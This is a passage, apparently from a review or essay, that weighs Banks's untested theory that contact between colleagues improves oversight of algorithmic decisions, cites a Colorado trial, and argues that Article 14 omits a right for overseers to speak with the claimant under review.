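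Banks proposes a theory but doesn't test it. Contact between people doesn't always improve decisions, because colleagues who have all seen the same wrong prediction may reassure each other that it is right. But the Colorado trial gives her theory some support, since the tool improved fairness more in larger teams.

Her account also suggests a practical gap in the law. Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do with a system, such as interpret its output or stop it, but it doesn't require that the overseer be able to talk to the person whose case is under review. A conversation may be the only way to learn that a claimant missed an interview because her father was dying.
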